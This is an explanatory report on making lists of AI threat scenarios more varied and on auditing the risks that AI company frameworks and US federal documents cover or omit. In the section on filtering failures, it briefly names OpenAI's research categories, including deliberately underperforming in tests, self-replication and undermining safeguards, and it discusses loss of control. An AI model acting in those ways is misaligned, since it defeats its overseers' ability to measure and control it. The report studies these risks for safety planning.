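Grading scenarios one at a time measures their quality but not the variety of the whole pool. Suppose the firm behind the recipe chatbot asks a model for 20 threat scenarios and gets 20 convincing stories about allergies, one for nuts, one for milk, one for shellfish and so on. A reviewer who graded each story separately might give them all full marks, yet the firm would have learned about only one failure mode. A less polished list that included a stolen customer database and a teenager planning a dangerous diet would get lower marks but be more useful.

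A source can produce good ideas that lack variety. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) compared 200 ideas from GPT-4 with 200 that business students had produced in 2021, all for products that college students might buy for under $50. People of college age rated how likely they were to buy each product. GPT-4 supplied 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas, but its ideas were much more alike than the students'.

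Terwiesch and colleagues used embeddings to measure the diversity of each pool of ideas. An embedding is a list of numbers that software computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Comparing two embeddings gives a similarity score, usually between 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for texts that mean the same. The researchers averaged the score over every pair of ideas in a pool and subtracted the average from 1 to get the pool's diversity. The students' pool had a diversity of 0.773, and GPT-4's had 0.585 when given the same instructions.

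Embedding similarity also depends on wording, so it can misrepresent how alike two ideas are. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, give the example of two people's differently worded suggestions to eat more fruit, which had a similarity of only 0.37. A smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, both from a language model, scored 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors and apps.

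Deng and colleagues sorted each fitness idea by the kind of exercise it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product, then counted how many of the 810 possible combinations each pool of ideas covered. By this count, people still produced more varied ideas than a model with no special prompt, but the gap had looked two to three times as large when measured with embeddings. Wording doesn't explain the whole gap, though. When Terwiesch and colleagues had a model rewrite all 400 product ideas in its own style, at least 80% of the gap remained.

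### A contest between people and GPT-4

*The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2024) compared human and GPT-4 ideas for businesses that would reuse materials and cut waste. The human ideas came from a contest that drew 125 people from various industries, and the researchers prompted GPT-4 for the others. Three hundred evaluators each rated 13 of the 234 entries. They rated the human entries more novel, both on average and among the most novel entries. They rated the GPT-4 entries more viable, more valuable financially and environmentally, and better overall.

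GPT-4 also produced better entries when the researchers asked for one after another and told it to make each differ from those before than when they asked for each independently. In an earlier version of the paper, Boussioux and colleagues report that this instruction made the entries more novel without making them less valuable.

The contest asked for problems as well as solutions, and looking for problems is closer to writing threat scenarios. When Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed the entries, the problems people identified had an average similarity of 0.254. For GPT-4's problems, the average ranged from 0.448 to 0.642, depending on the prompt. Even if embeddings exaggerate the difference, GPT-4 seems to have repeated the same few problems.

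Merging human and model-written scenarios will probably produce a similar pattern. The model's scenarios may look more plausible individually, so a reviewer who keeps only the most convincing entries could discard much of what people added.

### Why a model repeats itself

Deng and colleagues offer two explanations, both borrowed from research on people. The first is that each person knows a different part of what humanity knows. A birdwatcher who is asked to propose a fitness product might suggest a hiking app that follows migrating birds, which few other people would think of. A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, but training blends that knowledge, and each new conversation starts from the same blend. The second explanation is fixation, in which early ideas influence later ones.

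Ninety-nine people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, each suggested ten fitness products. Together, the people covered 208 combinations and the GPT-4o sessions covered 89. But within a session, GPT-4o explored as fast as a person did, with each new idea adding about one new category out of a possible three. The model's main weakness was that all its sessions started in much the same place.

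This explains an odd result in the study by Terwiesch and colleagues. The natural way to imitate a crowd is to ask for one idea in each of 100 new conversations. When they did this with GPT-4o, the diversity of the pool fell to 0.452, compared with 0.679 when the model wrote long lists. A company that asks a chatbot the same question in 100 new conversations is still drawing mostly on a single source.

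### Remedies

If sessions start in the same place, giving each one a different persona should make their results more varied. Deng and colleagues drew 99 personas at random from a public collection, including "a retired politician who has successfully campaigned for library funding". GPT-4o covered 208 combinations with these personas, as many as the people did. Personas of well-known fitness entrepreneurs raised the total only to 164, perhaps because the model associates such people with one another. A firm that wants varied threat scenarios might therefore do better with randomly chosen personas than with famous security experts.

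But with ordinary personas, the model stuck more closely to its character's concerns, so it explored less as each session went on. Deng and colleagues countered this with a staged prompt that had the model write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then write the ideas out. They gave people similar staged instructions for comparison. The table shows how many combinations 83 people or sessions covered in each case.

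| Who wrote the ideas | Combinations covered |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85 |
| GPT-4o with the staged prompt | 152 |
| People with staged instructions | 184 |
| People | 196 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary personas and the staged prompt | 240 |

The bottom row is the best evidence that a model can match or beat a crowd for variety, though the count doesn't measure whether the extra ideas were good. The staged prompt helped the model less when it wrote its ten ideas one at a time, as most of the people had, so part of the gain came from writing them all at once. The prompt didn't help people, who may find it harder than a model does to drop a line of thought when asked.

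Terwiesch and colleagues tried a wider range of remedies on their own task. All the GPT-4o rows in this table come from the same version of the model.

| How the ideas were produced | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Pool of models from four developers | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o solving problems that students had picked | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with a random design constraint | 0.735 |
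| GPT-4o drafting ideas, then revising them | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with a random Shakespeare sonnet in the prompt | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o with no help | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o making each idea bolder, twice | 0.575 |

Asking for bolder ideas backfired because the model kept adding the same touches, especially scents. Stranger personas, including Martians, made the ideas less like the students' but left them similar to one another. Adding sonnets to the prompt hardly helped, probably because a random addition has to relate to the task. A requirement such as "The product must fold flat" gives a model a new starting point, which a sonnet mostly doesn't.

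The four-developer pool combined models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and its score was statistically indistinguishable from the students'. However, it gained very little over its best single model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 0.756 alone. The safer conclusion is that pooling protects against picking a bad model, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, which scored only 0.495 because it repeatedly suggested desk organisers.

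Evidence also suggests that models from different companies produce similar ideas. *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from five developers on 81 design tasks, from irrigation systems to political campaign messages, using 25 kinds of prompt. Plain requests to go beyond obvious answers and include wild ones raised novelty more than most of the elaborate creativity methods that consultants use. But the models' answers stayed similar to one another whatever the prompt, and leaned heavily towards digital technology.

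Here too, ideas became more novel without becoming more varied. When Carichon and colleagues added a surprising adjective to a task, the ideas moved further from the usual answers but closer to each other. An organiser who asks a model for "surprising" threats may therefore get scenarios that are all surprising in the same way.

*IDEAFix* and the product-idea study made different comparisons, which may be why they seem to disagree about pooling. Carichon and colleagues had no human group, so they can't show that people would have varied more. Terwiesch and colleagues included one but tested only one task. Nearly all of Kauk's 241 models gave the same main cause of an AI catastrophe, so counting four models as four independent opinions would be unwise.

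Newer models may not solve the problem. Most of the later models that Terwiesch and colleagues tested, up to February 2025, produced more varied pools than the original GPT-4. Deng and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model. Ten first ideas, each from a different session, covered 4.2 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o and 14.3 for people. The two studies measured different things, since the models in the Terwiesch study wrote long lists, but the newer result is more worrying for anyone who runs many short sessions.

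### More ideas from the same model

Because a model's ideas cost almost nothing, an organisation could ask for thousands of them instead of devising better prompts. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this by finding the closest GPT-4o idea to each of the 200 student ideas. The average distance was 0.546 with 100 GPT-4o ideas and 0.478 with 1,000, and it was still falling. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. Generating more ideas filled in the area around the model's usual answers faster than it reached the students' most unusual ideas.

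The students' product ideas that differed most from GPT-4's also tended to be ones that customers wouldn't buy. Although a manufacturer could reasonably ignore those ideas, a safety team couldn't reasonably ignore a failure that almost everybody finds unlikely, because it may be one that nobody has defended against.

### Estimating what every source missed

A merged list still contains only scenarios that at least one source named. The number of failure modes, including those no source named, can be estimated with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, tag them and put them back, then catch some more and see how many have tags. For failure modes, one source's list is the first catch and another's is the second.

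All the figures in the following example are invented. Experts list 40 failure modes, members of the public list 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The public has therefore named 12 of the experts' 40, or 30%. If the public has also named 30% of all the failure modes that exist, its 30 entries are 30% of the total:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 58 different failure modes (40 + 30 − 12), so an estimated 42 remain unnamed.

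The calculation assumes that a failure on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Sources that read the same papers break this assumption, because their shared reading increases the overlap and so lowers the estimated total. Suppose there are 100 failure modes, but both groups have read the same well-known report and the overlap rises to 20. The formula now gives 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. The merged list has 50 entries, so the estimate implies that only ten failure modes are missing, when 50 are.

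Obvious failures have the same effect. If everyone thinks of hallucination, it will be on both lists even if the two groups have read nothing in common. The estimate can also be too high. An AI ethics panel and an AI safety panel might share only three entries because each knows little of the other's field, and the estimate would jump to 400. With no overlap, the formula gives no estimate.

The result also depends on who decides that two entries match. If a reviewer merges one more pair, such as "hacking" on one list and "cybersecurity" on the other, the overlap becomes 13 and the estimate falls from 100 to about 92.

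The estimate is best read as a minimum when expert frameworks cite one another. The same is true when an expert list is paired with a language model's, since the model was probably trained on the experts' work. A better pair would be two groups that have examined the same system but read few of the same sources, such as its engineers and hospital patients who use it. Both groups may still name the obvious failures, but they are less likely to repeat the same report.

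### When to stop asking

Another method needs only one pool, as long as somebody has recorded how often each idea came up. The Good-Turing rule, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the chance that the next idea will be new:

chance that the next idea is new ≈ ideas that occurred once ÷ all ideas collected

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a firm collects 100 ideas and that 25 of them each name a failure mode no other idea names. The chance that the next idea names a new failure mode is then about 25%, because an idea picked at random from the 100 has a 25% chance of naming one that is missing from the other 99.

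Deng and colleagues didn't apply the rule, but their figures show the kind of difference it is meant to detect. Going from 83 people to 99 added 160 ideas and 12 new combinations, or about one new combination for every 13 extra ideas. The same increase for GPT-4o with no persona added four combinations, or about one for every 40 extra ideas. By that stage, asking another person was much more productive than opening another session.

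The rule applies only to the next idea from the same source, asked in the same way. If only one of a model's 1,000 answers is unique, the chance that the next answer is new is about 0.1%. The same prompt is then unlikely to produce much more, but the list may still be incomplete, so it would be sensible to change the persona or go to a different source. The rule also gives the same weight to a new way to misspell a recipe and a new way to poison someone, so a team might keep collecting answers for a medical chatbot when the chance of a new one is 5%, but stop at 20% for a film guide.

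### Working with a model

People can also read a model's ideas before writing their own list of harms. *Farsight* tested the effect of this with its tool, which shows developers possible harms while they write a prompt. Forty-two Google employees first spent up to ten minutes listing harms from an email summariser without help. They then examined a different product using the full tool, a simpler version of it or a written guide. Finally, they listed harms from an article summariser, again without help.

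People who used the full tool listed an average of 2.42 more harms than at the start, those who used the simpler version listed 3.00 more, and those who used the written guide listed 0.14 fewer. The average likelihood and severity of the harms didn't measurably change, but the raters agreed so little with one another that a real change might not have shown up.

Some participants built on the tool's suggestions. One was shown two separate suggestions, that moderators might use a program for detecting toxic posts and that hate groups might use it to find recruits. The participant combined them and added that hate groups could send moderators death threats. Many participants also changed their starting point. Before using the tool, most began with what the technology might get wrong, and afterwards more of them began with who would use it.

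The researchers counted harms per person, so it is unclear how much the group's combined list grew. If fourteen people each add three harms, the combined list could gain 42 different harms or only three. Many participants adopted the tool's routine of listing uses, then the people affected, then the harms. That probably helped each of them, but it could also have made their lists more alike.

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, measured the variety of ideas across a group. They asked 486 people in the UK for new uses for car parts such as cameras and brakes. Some worked alone and some chatted freely with GPT-4.1. The rest first wrote an idea of their own, and then the model either rewrote it, suggested alternatives and additions, or offered facts and analogies and asked questions.

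When the model rewrote people's ideas, the results got the highest ratings but were less varied as a group than the ideas people started with. Its suggestions reduced variety slightly, while its questions increased variety and still improved the ratings. One participant had proposed using car cameras for video calls. After the model mentioned that the cameras can work in low light and infrared, the participant turned the idea into a security system that detects threats. In a sample of 20 conversations in which the model rewrote the idea, 18 people simply accepted the new version.

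A second experiment, in which 640 people worked on product ideas for students, partly confirmed this. Questions again led to a more varied pool than a single rewrite did, but not clearly more varied than rewriting in several steps. Suggestions, which had narrowed the pool of car ideas, this time led to a more varied pool than either kind of rewriting. Maier and colleagues think people used the suggestions as inspiration instead of just adopting them because they had to find a real need before they could propose a product. Writing a threat scenario also starts with a problem, so suggestions might narrow the pool less there, but nobody has tested this.

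### Before or after the model's list

An organiser who wants both human and model ideas has good reason to ask people for theirs before showing them the model's. The students who saw a shortened fault tree largely overlooked what it left out, and people who heard that "area X" could be a bakery went on to suggest other places that sell food. Deng and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants borrowed from examples even after researchers told them not to.

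The evidence from co-creation is less clear. None of these studies randomly assigned people to write a full list either before or after reading a model's. In the first experiment by Maier and colleagues, people who could chat with the model from the start produced a pool of ideas as varied as that of people who wrote first and then answered questions. In the second, the chat group's pool was more varied. Maier and colleagues suspect that some people in that group ignored the limits of the task, which would make their ideas look more varied without making them more useful.

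Having people write their own lists first still seems the better choice, mainly because it has little downside. They can read the model's list as soon as they finish and add whatever it brings to mind, as *Farsight*'s users did. If they read the model's list first, they can no longer write one uninfluenced by it. Capture-recapture also requires separate first lists, because if people have seen the model's list, the overlap depends partly on how much they copied or how hard they tried to avoid copying.

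A fair test would randomly assign people to write down failure modes before or after reading a shared list, then merge each group's answers and count the different failure modes. Counting per person could give the wrong answer, since reading the same list might lead each person to name more failure modes but the group to name fewer different ones.

The material people give a model also affects how varied its ideas are. When Terwiesch and colleagues showed GPT-4 six successful ideas from earlier students, its ideas became slightly more alike. When they gave GPT-4o a problem that a student had noticed and asked for a different solution, its ideas became more varied. So the recipe firm could ask night-shift nurses how they cook and shop, then ask a model what might go wrong in each situation. Giving the model the nurses' finished scenarios might mostly produce variations on them.

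Experts could then check the merged list. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) combined sources in roughly this way to choose policies against harms from AI in the news media. Members of the public proposed actions and rated how much they wanted each one. The four researchers, whose backgrounds include law and journalism, estimated the costs and marked some actions as impossible. A language model rewrote stories about each harm as if a set of policies were in force, then scored how much the harm decreased. For political manipulation alone, 31 proposed actions gave about two billion possible sets, so the researchers used a search program that repeatedly recombined the most promising sets.

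When the program ignored the cost ratings, 67% of its runs chose at least one action that the researchers had marked as impossible. One was to have social media companies label every AI-generated post, which current technology can't do reliably. When the program used the ratings, it excluded such actions automatically, so the 67% measures how often relying on the public and the model without experts led to impossible choices, not how well the experts judged. Barnett and colleagues had also picked the harms in advance and were only choosing among policies to address them, so their study doesn't test whether combining sources finds new harms.

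Under their rule, a single expert's objection removed an action. That suits policies that have to work today, but it would be risky for threat scenarios, because a failure that looks impossible now may become possible with the next model. An organisation could instead keep the scenario and write the expert's objection next to it.

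## Were missing failures unimagined or left out?

An objection written next to a scenario also shows outsiders that someone considered the failure. Most organisations publish only the scenarios they kept, so readers can't tell whether nobody thought of a missing failure or somebody filtered it out.

If a company's staff never thought of a failure, the company should ask other people, such as the hospital pharmacist who has watched colleagues ignore safety alerts. But that won't help much if the staff thought of the failure and left it out, because the company will probably leave out the pharmacist's ideas for the same reason.

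### Evidence that would tell them apart

Deliberate omission is easier to prove than a lack of imagination. If an earlier draft, list of exclusions or policy on another subject names the failure, somebody in the organisation had thought of it. No document can prove that nobody had. If a failure is missing from everything an organisation wrote, its staff probably hadn't thought of it, but someone may have raised it in an unrecorded meeting. In a large company, one team may also know about a failure that the people who wrote the threat model have never heard of.

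OpenAI's treatment of persuasion, the risk that AI systems will manipulate what people believe or do, is an example of such evidence. The company's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, sets out which dangerous abilities it tests its models for. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI released its o1 model after rating it a "medium" risk for persuasion.

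The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, no longer tracks persuasion. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that other policies will deal with it. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU law, covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI had therefore thought of persuasion, tested for it and chosen to move it elsewhere.

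### Twelve company frameworks

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%.

Identifying risks made up a quarter of each company's score. To do well on known risks, a company had to cover the main ones in the research literature, including weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research and loss of control, and give reasons for any it left out. To do well on unknown risks, it had to commit to having both its own staff and outsiders do an open-ended search before it released a model. It also had to explain why the searchers had enough time, access and expertise.

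| Company | Covers known risks | Explains exclusions | Searches for unknown risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 7% |
| Meta | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 10% | 7% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% |
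| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% |

Amazon left out persuasion and loss of control without giving a reason, and xAI did the same with persuasion and automated AI research. Meta didn't mention loss of control. It published criteria for including a risk but didn't explain why the risks it left out didn't meet them. Microsoft, Magic and Naver also gave no reasons for their choices. Amazon's omission of loss of control may be only partial, because it did cover automated AI research, which Stelling and colleagues sometimes treat as an example of loss of control.

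Somebody at these companies had very likely heard of the missing risks. They were prominent in the research literature, and Google DeepMind's framework covered weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research. The companies more likely chose to leave these risks out than failed to think of them, although the scores can't show why.

Cohere was unusual in stating its reasons for leaving risks out. It excluded nuclear and radiological weapons and AI systems that copy themselves because it considered studies of these dangers "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Critics can dispute that judgement, but it shows that Cohere had thought of these risks.

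The last column of the table is more relevant to whether missing failures were unimagined. Nine companies scored zero and the other three scored 10% or less, so the frameworks contain almost no commitment to look for dangers outside the listed categories before release. OpenAI's first framework acknowledged that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and described staff dedicated to finding new categories of risk, but the company later removed the commitment to find them. Meta does more after release. It plans periodic workshops with experts and may add "entirely new risk domains", though it hasn't said how often it will hold the workshops.

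A company with a low score may still search for new risks. Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, so they would have missed a search described in a research paper or carried out privately. They also scored whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. Several of them work at SaferAI, which helped write the framework of G42, one of the companies they assessed.

The scores also describe policies as they stood in 2025. Anthropic's row in the table covers a framework that it replaced in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. The company published a long explanation of the changes.

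### OpenAI's framework and the 24 subdomains

Coggins and colleagues compared OpenAI's April 2025 framework with the 24 subdomains of the AI Risk Repository. For each risk, they checked whether evaluation by OpenAI was required, requested or only allowed under the framework's wording.

| What the framework provides for | Subdomains |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation | Cyberattacks and weapons; dangerous capabilities; governance failure |
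| Some research | Competitive dynamics; AI pursuing its own goals; lack of capability or robustness |
| Evaluation allowed but not requested | The other 18, including discrimination, privacy, fraud, overreliance, job quality and multi-agent risks |

Even the three subdomains in the top row have gaps. The framework provides for tests of whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, but not high-yield explosives or lethal autonomous weapons. Coggins and colleagues found that the framework doesn't strictly require any evaluation, because OpenAI's chief executive can make decisions without the company's safety advisers.

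The mapping shows only what one document commits OpenAI to examine, so the company may still address the subdomains in the bottom row. For example, the framework leaves OpenAI free to test its chatbots for discrimination, and Coggins and colleagues didn't check whether it did so under other policies.

The mapping was still relevant on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the Preparedness Framework to a new model and linked to the April 2025 update. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. A new version could move some of the 18 subdomains out of the bottom row, so it is worth checking the mapping against the latest text.

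It is also unclear who would look for new categories. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### How companies filter out failures they know about

Severity thresholds are the most visible filter. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI counts a capability as relevant only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

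Emotional dependency on chatbots would probably fail these tests, because it develops slowly and many people could recover from it. Whether it counted as severe would depend on whether the company judged each case alone or added up the harm to millions of users. Gradual disempowerment might count as both severe and irreversible, but it would be very hard to measure.

Companies also set different thresholds. Stelling and colleagues quote xAI's threshold for misuse as more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. An attack of this kind that killed 500 people would exceed xAI's threshold but fall short of OpenAI's. Two companies could therefore imagine the same attack and publish different threat models.

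A company may also leave out a danger it considers severe because it is hard to measure. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five "research categories" that could lead to severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for the three areas the company tracks most closely. They are nuclear and radiological weapons, working independently for long periods, deliberately underperforming in tests, self-replication and undermining safeguards. Most of these are aspects of loss of control, so OpenAI had clearly thought of that danger even though it wasn't one of the three areas.

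A good argument for this filter is that a company can't enforce a limit on something it can't measure. But a failure left off the list may never get a test, and the lack of a test then becomes the reason to leave it off again. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by committing to develop tests for its research categories. Cohere didn't say what evidence would persuade it to add the risks it excluded.

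Companies also have a legal reason to write less. California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. A company that promises to test for persuasion could therefore be fined for not doing so, a risk it avoids by leaving persuasion out of its framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may create liability, but argue that accountability is the purpose of a framework.

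But the law can also make companies mention more failures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers manipulation and loss of control, exists because of legal requirements. The effect depends on whether the law punishes companies for breaking promises, for failing to make them, or both.

An organisation's remit or a document's purpose can exclude failures that the organisation's staff know well. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examined the annual reports that public companies file with US regulators. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. The researchers then read 444 statements about AI risk from 50 companies' 2024 reports. These reports averaged 11 sentences about legal risks, eight about competition and five about harms to society.

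None of the 50 reports, which are meant to tell investors what could hurt the business, mentioned dangerous AI capabilities, multi-agent risks, environmental harm or AI displacing workers. The sample included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Around the same time, these companies or their AI labs were publishing frameworks about dangerous capabilities, so they had thought of this risk but left it out of their reports.

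The gap is narrower than it sounds, because many reports did mention criminals using AI for cyberattacks or fraud, which the researchers counted separately. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest liability may also discourage companies from admitting their products' flaws. The large technology companies tended to blame misuse by others and seldom acknowledged their own part in creating a risk.

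Of the reasons for leaving out a risk, commercial interest is the hardest to prove, since few people would write down that they had dropped one to protect sales. Timing can be a clue. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and in August it published the framework without them. Anthropic weakened a security standard a week before it released Claude Opus 4, which had to meet that standard.

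Neither case shows that a company deleted a failure mode for profit. Both companies kept listing the relevant dangers and changed only what they promised to do about them, and they may have had sound technical reasons. Outsiders have more reason to be suspicious when a company changes its rules without explanation just before or after a product would have broken them.

### Should a catastrophe framework be narrow?

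Companies can defend short lists by arguing that a framework for catastrophes should be narrow. Preventing a biological attack takes different tests and specialists from preventing a biased hiring decision, and covering every harm in one document might draw attention away from the worst ones. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework is only one part of its approach to safety. In September 2026 the company announced that its Astra model had reached the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold, so the short list did include a danger that soon needed attention.

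This is a good reason to leave discrimination out of such a framework, but it can't justify Meta's or Amazon's silence on loss of control. Many researchers consider loss of control one of the most catastrophic risks, so even a narrow framework should cover it or include a reason for leaving it out.

The defence also depends on another policy covering whatever the framework omits. For persuasion, OpenAI refers to its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, its investigations of misuse, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. These policies mostly govern how a model behaves and what customers do with it. If persuasion were a tracked category, OpenAI would also have to measure how persuasive a model was and add safeguards if the result was too high.

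The *Frontier Governance Framework* makes the defence more convincing, because it covers assessing and mitigating harmful manipulation. However, OpenAI says that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and includes practices beyond what the law requires. Persuasion may therefore get only the legally required treatment, while biological weapons get more. Readers can't check this for most of the other companies, because their frameworks don't identify which policy covers the missing risks.

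The Delphi panel of 272 experts gave 18 subdomains each a 10% or higher chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without extra precautions. OpenAI's framework provides for evaluation or research in only six subdomains, so at least 12 of those 18 get neither. The panel's probabilities are expert judgements, and its threshold for a catastrophe, which included $100 billion in losses, was lower than OpenAI's. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that OpenAI's criteria exclude some risks that many specialists consider potentially catastrophic.

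### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most capable models, requires developers to always consider four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also compile a broader list of possible large-scale harms to health, safety, fundamental rights and society, then decide which of them their model could cause.

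For each risk they identify, developers must write scenarios of how it could lead to harm. The Code doesn't fix the number or length of these scenarios and requires only that they be appropriate. Developers must also do open-ended testing, which could reveal behaviour nobody had predicted.

The four compulsory risks address filtering, because a developer that follows the Code can't omit loss of control without comment, as Meta did in the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed. Developers also have to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so the regulator may see material that the public doesn't. But the Code leaves much of the filtering to developers, who decide which risks on the broader list are serious enough to pursue.

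The broader list and the open-ended tests are better suited to finding failures that nobody imagined, but they may achieve little if developers treat them as a formality. The *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a developer's policy, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* both name the same four risks, and the first adds a search for "any additional systemic" ones. Like the people who saw the shortened fault tree, developers who start with four official risks may find it harder to think of others.

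Regulators could check for this by counting how many developers identify a risk that the Code doesn't name. If almost none do, the search probably isn't working. The AI Office could also ask developers which risks they considered and rejected, and why.

### Gaps in US government documents

Government documents have gaps too. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues' *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) analysed 684 federal documents about AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that hadn't become law. A language model had sorted the documents by the repository's 24 subdomains and recorded whether each described detailed measures against a risk or mentioned it only briefly.

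Nearly half of the documents (332) mentioned security weaknesses in AI systems. The table compares the documents' coverage of some other risks with that of the expert frameworks in the repository.

| Risk | Federal documents that mention it | Federal documents with detailed measures | Expert frameworks that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 251 (37%) | 41 | 21% |
| False or misleading information | 91 (13%) | 25 | 37% |
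| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 | 63% |
| Loss of human agency | 64 (9%) | 16 | About a third |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 | About half |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 (1%) | 1 | 7% |
| AI welfare | 0 | 0 | 3% |

Most of the federal percentages are lower, as expected, since a bill about one subject will mention fewer risks than a framework that surveys the field. The order of the risks is more informative. Experts mention discrimination three times as often as competition, but in federal documents competition comes up almost three times as often.

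US law has dealt with discrimination for decades, so federal officials must have thought of it. The dataset leaves out most general laws that don't refer to AI, and those laws may already cover a biased hiring program. The Delphi panel rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but for each of the repository's seven broad domains, fewer than 30% of the documents on that domain mention finance. This gap may have the same explanation, because banks already have to follow many rules that don't mention AI.

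Brief mentions are also evidence that writers thought of a harm, even if they proposed little to deal with it. Environmental harm appears in 38 documents, but only two describe detailed measures against it. Another 16 mention AI reducing the value of human work and creativity, none in detail. Hung and colleagues suggest that such issues affect many groups with conflicting interests, which makes agreement difficult.

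Officials are more likely to have been unaware of multi-agent risks. Only nine documents mention them, and it is less clear which older law would apply when several companies' AI systems interact badly. Hung and colleagues point to the technical difficulty of the subject and to uncertainty about who would be responsible. Either could have led officials to overlook the risks or to set them aside. The final documents can't show which happened, but committee records and early drafts might.

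The classifications are uncertain because the project that produced them compared language models with human reviewers on only six documents before using a model to classify the rest. All three audits also depend on risks that researchers had already catalogued. The Coggins and Hung audits used the repository's subdomains, and the Stelling audit cited the same work as a guide to the main risks. A government or company could therefore omit gradual disempowerment, which has no subdomain of its own, without the omission appearing as a gap in the Coggins or Hung audit.

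## Which failures were named before they happened?

Researchers can wait for something to go wrong and then see who had warned of it, which is a harder check than an audit. But so many people have written about AI that somebody has predicted almost everything, and a warning is easy to find once a failure is famous, so the check is fair only if researchers set the rules before they know the results.

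### What a fair test would involve

A researcher would collect a list of failures from each source on the same day and seal the lists. Testing language models on past events would be quicker, but the models may just reproduce news from their training data. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) therefore separates events before a model's training cutoff from later ones, which require reasoning.

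An older model given a search engine limited to earlier dates can still pick up hints of later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a date-limited search that returned an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant only because of the events of 6 January 2021. Tools such as *Farsight*, which look up past incidents while suggesting harms, would have to run without the incident lookup.

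The researcher also has to decide in advance how closely a scenario must match an event. In the material that Rao and colleagues collected, one developer warned that a video model "outputs realistic faces". A generous judge could count that as predicting romance scams, faked nudes and fake politicians, but a strict one could reject all three. A workable rule might require a scenario to name the kind of system, who gets hurt and how. Two judges could then apply it without knowing who wrote each scenario.

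False alarms have to count too, or the longest list will usually score best. In an invented example, 20 different failures happen within five years. Experts had listed ten scenarios, of which four came true, and a language model had listed 200, of which 12 came true. The model named 60% of the failures in advance and the experts named 20%, but 40% of the experts' scenarios came true, compared with 6% of the model's.

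A scenario that doesn't come true isn't necessarily a mistake, since only about one in twenty scenarios given a 5% chance should happen. Each source should attach a probability and a deadline to every scenario, so that researchers can compare the probabilities with how often the scenarios happened in time.

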